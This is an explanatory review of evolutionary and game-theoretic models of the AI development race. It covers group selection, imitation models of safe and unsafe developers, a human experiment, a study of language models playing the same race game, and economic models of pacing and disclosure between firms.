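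The quail experiment by Muir and colleagues suggests how much kinship matters. They bred quail for weight at 43 days, keeping them 16 to a cage with either relatives or unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Deaths before weighing were 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones. The tenfold difference in weight gain reflects the selection method as well as kinship. The method used information from relatives to choose breeders, so it selected for the performance of the whole cage only when cage mates were related.

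### From hens to institutions

People can form groups without being related, which makes the theory more promising for human institutions than for most animals. In *Multilevel cultural evolution* (2023), Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues argue that practices spread when groups that adopt them do better than others. They build on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who found that communities can manage shared forests, pastures and fisheries without privatising them or handing control to the state. Ostrom identified eight design principles behind their successes. In Wilson and colleagues' generalised version, the first principle gives the group a clear membership and purpose, the next five coordinate members and restrain self-serving behaviour, and the last two apply the same ideas to relations between groups.

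A survey asked people to describe their workplace and another group they knew well. Groups that followed the principles more closely also performed better, and workplaces scored lower than other groups on all eight principles. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with hens, because the same people judged both how closely a group followed the principles and how well it performed, and success may make a group seem fair and well run. Wilson also co-founded ProSocial World, which promotes these ideas.

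Cooperation inside a group may also make it a more dangerous rival. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that concern for one's own nation can lead to international conflict, and that most large-scale problems come from behaviour that helps a smaller group. Muir said in the interview that nations whose people cooperate with one another are among the strongest competitors abroad. A laboratory with loyal staff, or a country whose companies share chips and talent, might therefore race more effectively. Selection between groups can slow a race only if the group that benefits includes the rivals.

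### Whether any of this protects a careful AI developer

With only a few companies, assortment (r) starts below zero. Suppose five developers all compete with each other and two are careful. Each careful developer has one careful rival out of four, but each careless one has two, so r is −1/4. In a fully connected group of N players, r is always −1/(N − 1), because nobody can be their own partner. Researchers have also modeled the AI race on networks, but a handful of companies that watch each other closely form a nearly fully connected group, and in a fully connected group selection always opposes cooperators.

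The danger is also shared. If a developer's restraint lowers the chance of a catastrophe, it does so for everyone, including developers who show no restraint. A careful developer can't direct this benefit to other careful developers. Because every company gets the same benefit, restraint only puts the careful developer at a disadvantage when investors compare the companies.

The Earth also has no competitors. If there were many worlds, those that raced recklessly might destroy themselves while careful ones survived and spread, like mats on different reeds. Muir insisted that group selection requires some groups to fail so that new ones can take their place, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no group to do so. Wilson and colleagues anticipate this objection for global problems in general, and reply that people can select on behalf of the whole planet by making its welfare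 the explicit goal, trying different policies and copying those that work. This is possible, but it is deliberate government rather than selection between groups. It needs people who already agree on the goal and can make others follow the policy, and without them it doesn't explain how rivals would come to cooperate. Trial and error is also a poor way to prevent a disaster that can happen only once.

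Partner choice offers more hope. Developers need customers, staff and investors, who can all choose whom to deal with. Two developers might have equally good products and share 1,000 customers who each bring in 1 unit of income. If customers choose at random, each developer earns 500. The careful one spends 100, a fifth of its income, on safety and is left with 400. If some customers deliberately choose the careful developer while the rest still choose at random, each deliberate choice moves half a unit of income, on average, from the careless developer to the careful one, which narrows the gap by 1. The careful developer is therefore ahead if more than 100 customers, one in ten, choose deliberately.

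The minority who choose deliberately must be able to recognise a careful developer. If they are wrong a quarter of the time, they have to make up one in five customers instead of one in ten. If they can only guess, no number is enough. Taylor and Day suggest that players might judge a partner by traits that reliably indicate its likely behaviour, or through a phase of negotiation. An outside inspection might be a reliable indicator, but a safety promise that requires no action is not, because careless developers can make it too.

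Customers also choose according to what affects them. A hospital may pay more for a system that makes fewer errors or protects patients' records, but it has little reason to pay for lowering a risk that falls on the whole world. So companies could respond to market pressure by making reliable products and still race to build more dangerous systems. If the winner of that race could dominate everyone else, losing some customers might not matter to it. Staff may care more about the wider risk, and a company that depends on a few skilled researchers can't easily ignore them. Investors can push for speed or caution, depending on whether they expect to profit from winning the race or to lose from an accident.

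The Center for Humane Technology's podcast presents Wilson's work as a reason to hope that whole technology companies can cooperate so that all of them succeed. Careful companies could try this by forming a club that reserves some benefits for its members, which would deliberately raise r. If they kept their safety research to themselves, non-members would become more dangerous, and members would share that danger. Access to customers or computing power would be a better reward, because withholding it does not make an outsider's systems less safe.

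Any such protection has to work when careful companies compete with careless ones. Muir recalled a pig-breeding company that had produced peaceful animals by selecting groups. New owners got rid of these pigs because they lost fights when mixed with ordinary pigs, and such mixing was common in the industry. Similarly, a careful company that does well among cautious customers at home could do badly in a foreign market where buyers look only at price and performance. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, doubts that mechanisms like these will restrain AI systems themselves.

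## Evolutionary models and experiments on the AI race

Evidence from viruses, hens and computer tournaments applies to AI developers only by analogy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model of the AI race itself. Two developers compete to be the first to dominate a field of AI, which takes W steps. In each round, a developer that works safely bears a cost c and advances one step, while one that works unsafely avoids that cost and advances s steps, so it needs only W/s rounds. The two also divide a benefit b from their current products each round, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split equally if they tie. An unsafe developer runs a risk p of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned.

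Developers follow one of three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means that they play tit for tat. All of them belong to a population of 100 in which the successful attract imitators. A developer with payoff f₁ adopts the strategy of another with payoff f₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

where β is the strength of selection. If β is zero, developers copy each other at random.

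### Two thresholds in a short race

In a short race, the prize dwarfs everything a developer earns on the way. In the main simulations B is 10,000, b is 4 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round. Leaving out b and c gives these average payoffs per round:

- R = B/2W, because two safe developers share the prize after W rounds;
- S = 0, because a safe developer loses to an unsafe one;
- T = (1 − p)sB/W, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize in W/s rounds, unless it suffers a setback; and
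- P = (1 − p)sB/2W, because two unsafe developers share the prize after W/s rounds.

Developers as a group do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when R is larger than P. Dividing both sides by B/2W leaves 1 > (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s

Selection favours safe developers over unsafe ones, in the sense that safety is risk-dominant, when R + S is larger than T + P. The same division leaves 1 > 3(1 − p)s, or

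p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. They separate three zones, shown here with B/2W set to 1.

| Risk of a setback (p) | R | S | T | P | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Innovation: unsafe work spreads, and developers earn more if all are unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Dilemma: unsafe work spreads, but developers earn more if all are safe |
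| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Compliance: safe work spreads, and developers earn more if all are safe |

In the innovation zone, unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time that safe ones take and rarely suffer for it. Han and colleagues conclude that rules to slow them down would do harm. Such rules would be unnecessary in the compliance zone, where developers already have enough reason to be careful. Regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone, because developers there imitate one another and end up with a result that is worse for all of them.

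The dilemma zone contains two games. T exceeds R until p reaches 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 33 and 67 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent it is a stag hunt, which safe developers will probably lose. At 70 per cent, for example, universal safety is stable, but safe work spreads only if more than 82 per cent of developers already work safely. Even in this model, racing can be the likely result without being the only equilibrium.

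Reciprocity does nothing to move these boundaries. A conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round, copies it from then on and never catches up, so the rival takes the whole prize. Additional developers make matters worse. With N of them in the same race, the collective threshold stays where it was, but selection favours safety only if

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

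With five developers and s at 1.5, that is 94 per cent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

### When the race is long

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and current income decides the result. It now matters whether customers find out about unsafe work. Let d be the chance that they do so in a given round and refuse the product. Two safe developers each earn b/2 − c per round, and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − p)(1 − d²)b/2. Universal safety therefore pays better when

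p > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − d²))

When b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 50 per cent if customers never find out and 33 per cent if they find out half the time.

In the second case, safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones even if setbacks never happen, because they gain the customers of a rival who has been caught. With a 20 per cent risk of a setback, for example, unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each per round if all were unsafe, and safe ones earn 1, but imitation still leads the population to safety. This reverses the dilemma, and Han and colleagues advise regulators to encourage risk-taking in such a race.

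If customers never find out, the reversed dilemma depends on conditionally safe developers. They can hold their own against unsafe ones once the risk of a setback exceeds 25 per cent, although universal safety gives higher payoffs only above 50 per cent. But the payoff table assigns them no risk of a setback, even when they have copied an unsafe rival for almost the whole race. If they ran the same risk as the rival, their threshold would also be 50 per cent and this version of the dilemma would disappear.

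### Who bears the risk and whose income counts

The advice to encourage unsafe work depends on the model's assumption that setbacks fall on the developer that caused them. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a follow-up that adds rewards and sanctions to the model, defends this assumption by arguing that the risks of a race in one field of AI fall more on individual developers or users than on everybody. The assumption is reasonable for a faulty product, but not for a system that escapes human control.

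Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster destroys the safe rival's earnings as well, and found the same thresholds for a short race. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a safe developer that loses a short race has earned almost nothing and so has almost nothing to lose. The test does not cover disasters that take away more than a developer earned from the race.

"Welfare" in the model means the average income of developers, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. Suppose that each setback also harms outsiders nine times as much as it harms the developer. In a short race, universal safety is then better for developers and outsiders combined when 1 > s(1 − 10p), which at s = 1.5 means any risk above 3.3 per cent. Imitators ignore harm to outsiders, so the threshold for selection stays at 78 per cent, and the dilemma zone now runs from 3 to 78 per cent, taking in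 most of what was the innovation zone.

The innovation zone also exists only because the model measures income per round, which makes finishing sooner valuable in itself. That measure is right if every finished race leads straight to another one like it, but total income is better if the prize can be won only once. In that case, two safe developers get B/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)B/2 each, so universal safety is better at any risk above zero. The threshold for selection falls to 67 per cent, regardless of the speed of unsafe work. An early finish may still benefit the public greatly, for example by bringing forward a medical treatment, but the model does not include such benefits.

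A population of 100 imitators could fairly represent some markets. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* points out that there are hundreds of AI races with different goals, from digital marketing to military hardware. At the frontier there are only a few developers, and a small population again puts the careful ones at a disadvantage. With the same imitation rule and the same two-player races, the risk above which selection favours safety rises from 78 per cent to 85 per cent in a population of five and 90 per cent in a population of three. In a population of two, as in the doom model, selection does not favour safety at any risk below 100 per cent.

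The equations also leave out what developers believe about each other, even though the journal version of the paper, *To Regulate or Not*, opens with the warning that belief in a race can make it real.

### Developers with unequal connections

In the basic model, any developer may race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where most developers have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many, unsafe work became much less common in the dilemma zone of a short race. The reduction was larger when a developer's neighbours also tended to be each other's neighbours.

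The likely reason is that a hub earns more than other developers simply by running more races, so its neighbours copy it whether it is safe or unsafe. A safe hub then runs many races against other safe developers, while an unsafe hub runs many against other unsafe ones. In the dilemma zone, races between two safe developers yield higher payoffs than races between two unsafe ones, which gives safe hubs a lasting advantage.

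When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's income by its number of neighbours, the benefit disappeared and the results again looked like those of the grid. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether a company can enter ten races for the same cost as one. Companies that have to spread the same researchers and chips over all their projects are closer to the version in which the network makes no difference. The developers in this study also differ only in their connections. They all have the same speed and resources, so the study does not show what happens when one laboratory is far richer than the rest.

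Hubs can also be used to steer a population. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers in their model permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone of a short race, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe work among everyone else. In a long race, one permanently safe developer among a thousand, placed at the largest hub, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This happened even where universal safety is a loss in the model, so the same influence could suppress useful risks.

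Experiments with people give mixed support. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a few players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more selfish people. But *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled at similar levels of cooperation on several kinds of network, although theory had predicted that unequal networks would help cooperation. The main frontier AI laboratories also all compete with each other. One of them can lead by example only if the others think its caution is part of the reason for its success.

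### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the model for money. Their main analysis, released in July 2026, covers 338 participants from 172 pairs recruited online. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each player saw the other's last move, position and accumulated risk.

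In each round, a player earned 1 unit if both players were safe, 2 if both were unsafe, 2.4 for being unsafe alone and 0.6 for being safe alone. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

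The maximum risk changes the game. These are the expected earnings of players who never vary their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, each player does best by playing unsafe whatever the other does, and two players do slightly better if both are unsafe than if both are safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice and both do better if both are safe.

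Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they made unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, and their gambling choices did not predict how often they chose it.

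The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which the figure was 64 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis allows for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played on different dates and differed in make-up, with South Africans accounting for 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that lower risk made people less careful, but it clearly shows that many people will take a large risk when a rival might overtake them.

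The results did not support the study's predictions, so the researchers ran an exploratory analysis of what people did after each turn of the game. The coefficients below are changes in the log odds that a player chooses unsafe development, with p-values in brackets. A positive coefficient means unsafe play becomes more likely. The last column shows the kind of analysis the researchers had preregistered for their question about risk attitudes.

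| Predictor | Full exploratory model | Same model without the first move | Preregistered type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (0.002) | 0.640 (0.001) | 0.282 (0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (0.048) | −0.238 (0.113) | −0.286 (0.064) |
| Own last move was unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.620 (below 0.001) |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 (below 0.1) | | |

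A coefficient of 0.607 means that a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65 per cent of the time. In the last column, where the model allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the result just misses the usual standard of significance. Part of the larger effect may therefore reflect which players were paired rather than how they responded to each other.

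The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The figure of −0.296 applies only after a round in which both players were safe, and means that a player one step behind has about a third higher odds of playing unsafe than a player who is level. If the player's own last move was unsafe, the model's other terms reverse the sign, and being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler model, which assumes that position has the same effect after every kind of round, shows no significant effect. Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but this experiment found that effect only in some situations, in a post hoc analysis, and by a narrow margin.

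The design also could not show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but testing that advice would require a comparison group whose members developed the same technology alone or competed for a smaller prize.

### The model fitted to the experiment

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Three come from the original race model. The fourth starts with an unsafe move and then copies its rival, like the suspicious players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They added it because many participants had started unsafe and then responded to the other player.

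Always playing safe is not an equilibrium in this model at any of the three risk levels, because one unsafe move at the start beats an always-safe opponent by half a step. In a nine-round game, that move carries a 10 per cent risk even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. One early unsafe move can therefore benefit a player even when a fully unsafe race would be ruinous.

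When the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, the stable strategies are the one that is always unsafe and the one that opens unsafe, which play the same way when they meet. At 90 per cent, only the conditionally safe strategy is stable. Against an unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It collects about 17 units over nine rounds, while the rival wins the prize but probably loses everything. An unsafe player in its place would tie and expect 7 units. Coming second protects a player only because, under the rules, the winner's disaster never harms the loser.

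With strong selection, the four-strategy model predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels, but people behaved very differently. The model comes closer with weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy, which make the drop between the second and third risk levels more gradual. The researchers chose the fourth strategy and these settings after seeing the data, so the fit shows that reciprocity could explain the results but does not independently test that explanation.

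### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the two-player game to seven language models in August 2026, each playing a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and 54 for GPT-5.4-nano. Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. All the players had the same rules and payoffs, so the rules and payoffs alone did not determine whether they raced.

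The models also responded differently to risk. The next table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five models for which the study reports it. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
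| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. This is close to ideal for a pair of identical players, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones at the lower risk and far less at the higher one. However, two copies of one model may settle on safety more easily than two different models would, and the study did not test mixed pairs.

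GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but otherwise behaved very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every game into groups of similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Claude Opus 5 used two, both of which began with a safe move by each player, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns.

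The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next. It had 48 per cent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, and 51 per cent in the model for Claude Sonnet 5. In the model for GPT-5-nano it had 4 per cent, and the gap between the players had the most weight. A high weight means that the information helps to predict a choice, not that it caused the choice.

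Instructions to the agents had a much larger effect than anything in the human experiment. On a six-step scale of prompted personas, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. A company that let such agents make its decisions could therefore make them race or stop racing by changing a sentence in the prompt. Group size had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Each of these figures rests on only thirty games, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

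It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it knew the rules but could not follow the game.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of play | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
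| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

These failures show that a sensible-looking series of moves does not prove that a model has a strategy. The researchers did not give the other seven models the same test, so it is unclear whether those models were equally confused. Qwen's choices also depended on how the game was presented. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q but kept the payoffs the same, the story around the game affected Qwen's moves if P stood for safe, but not if Q did.

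## When forward-looking firms race and when they slow down

The developers in Han and colleagues' model copy whoever has done well, and each mostly bears its own setbacks. Economists who model the AI race usually assume instead that firms look ahead and that a disaster ruins all of them. Such firms have a selfish reason to slow down, but each knows that its rivals are weighing the same choice. Whether they race depends largely on how much a small lead is worth and how much they can observe about each other.

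Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team does not mind who succeeds when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

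Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader works at safety level s, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the trailing team overtakes if es is larger than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it works at a safety level of 0.2, and the race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4. A leader whose advantage is at least as large as e can work at complete safety without being overtaken.

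Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, reason differently. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of watching a rival succeed is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

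| Teams | Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The teams are equally rational in every row, but the risk ranges from zero to two thirds. It falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting (a higher µ) and when the teams care less about who wins. If µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for the teams to take no precautions.

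Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and they seldom win when there are many teams. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

More surprisingly, the race in the model is never most dangerous, and is usually safest, when teams have no idea where they stand. They can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, as they could if they knew a rival was just behind.

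### How much a small lead decides

In that model the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive the race is. If m is zero, the result is a coin toss. If m is very large, the firm with even the smallest lead wins, and the model reduces to the earlier one. At m = 6, a firm with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent.

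If states do not know their rival's capability, a more decisive race is always at least as dangerous as a less decisive one, because cutting safety then raises the chance of victory by more. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates whom. If he is right, agreements are harder to keep, and the race that follows is also more dangerous for whoever joins it.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge above m = 6 and safer below it. As an example of secrecy making matters worse, they cite the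 American missile programme of the 1950s, which sped up because of a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead, though this example only illustrates the model and does not test it.

A wide gap does not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work.

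The results so far assume that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which both sides' work endangers everyone, for instance because each runs hazardous tests. Part of what a state spends on safety then makes its rival's victory safer, and the state places little value on that. If both sides contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, they choose a safety level 45 per cent lower than when only the winner's precautions matter.

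### Pacing as an equilibrium

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once. Real companies can speed up or slow down as they watch each other, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the effect of these adjustments. The paper appeared in September 2026, the month several heads of AI companies called for pacing.

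Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it the firm is. Progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α.

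The simplest case has a constant hazard λ anywhere above the threshold. Let both firms start level with each other on the threshold, with a profit of 1 each, and let r be the rate at which they discount the future. If they pace together, both advance at speed g. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) in complete safety, and the whole stream is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race together, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the chance of losing everything works like extra discounting, and the stream is worth

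1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger than the other one, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. Suppose, per year, α is 0.6, β is 0.4, r is 0.25 and g is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 6.7 times the initial yearly profit. Racing is worth 10 times that profit at a hazard of 5 per cent a year, 6.7 times at 10 per cent and 4 times at 20 per cent.

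This calculation only shows which joint course pays better. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the better course need not be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh settle which courses are equilibria with a theorem about strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. For a constant hazard, it gives these regions:

| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing from a level start |
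| Between the two cutoffs | 10% to 30% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 30% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

When the hazard is low, no promise to slow down can hold. Either firm can break the promise and race, and it then faces the same danger as if both raced and earns at least as much.

In the middle region, the firms are in a situation like a stag hunt. If both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but recovers part of the loss because its rival has slowed too, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races regardless recovers nothing and loses the full (1 − g)α. When the benefit of slowing down is between these two losses, a firm gains by slowing down only if its rival does too.

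Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by staying on the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows. Racing forever is therefore no longer an equilibrium. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader on the threshold can wait for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety. Below the upper cutoff, the grim strategy from repeated games also works, with racing as the punishment.

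The lower cutoff for equilibrium is the hazard at which pacing becomes better for both firms. If the firms start level and see each other's moves at once, they can sustain permanent pacing whenever both prefer it. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because a firm that breaks away gains no lead before its rival responds. Below the cutoff, both firms prefer to race, but this may not be good for anyone else, since they count only their own lost profits and not the harm that a disaster does to others.

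Cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety either. In part of the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find another equilibrium, in which the firms' choices depend on the history of play. The firms take turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing. The numerical example meets the conditions for this equilibrium at a hazard of 20 per cent.

Where the firms start also matters, because capability above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. At 20 per cent, two level firms following the pacing strategy pause if safety would catch up in less than about two years, and otherwise race for ever. At 40 per cent, the limit is about three years. Firms already far beyond the threshold may therefore never stop, even where the danger is high enough to rule out racing from the threshold.

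If safety research speeds up so that g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 10 and 30 per cent to 4 and 12 per cent, because firms that pace now give up less growth. A higher hazard favours pacing directly. Patience also favours pacing, but only if the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, since patient firms care more about the worse dangers they would meet later. With a growing hazard, however, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability, because racers then move away from the threshold only slowly.

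In the model, both firms know where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how much risk they are running, and a firm that believes it is still below the threshold sees no reason to slow down.

### What the firms can see

Companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival's public products may understate its progress. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, and the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

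With the same figures as before, pacing is possible with a lag of up to about eight months if the hazard is 12 per cent a year, and up to just over three and a half years if it is 20 per cent. Above 30 per cent, pacing is possible with any lag, and below 10 per cent it fails however short the lag is. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. These limits may be too generous, because this version assumes that hidden models bring no benefit until they are deployed, whereas a real company could use them to speed up its research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

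Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but they studied a different kind of information. In their model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, so a team can use information about a rival only to judge whether cutting corners would change who wins. In the newer model, firms keep choosing, and information lets each one learn that the other has broken away while there is still time to react. In practice, one disclosure may have both effects. A company's published test results may show a rival both that the company has kept to an agreed speed and that the rival is only a few weeks behind. An inspector who reported only whether each company had kept to its limit would reveal less about how close the race is.

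Seeing more can also backfire when firms respond to each other. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms in that position, except that a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger lasts until both firms have stopped.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, every equilibrium ends in a halt. A firm keeps going only while the percentage that progress adds to its profit each year exceeds the hazard, meaning the annual rate of disaster. Suppose that progress always adds 20 per cent a year to a firm's profit, and that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points a year. Development then continues for ten years unless a disaster comes first, and the chance of a disaster within that time is 63 per cent,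 so a race that ends by itself can still be extremely dangerous. A monopolist would go just as far in this example, so removing the competitor would not always help.

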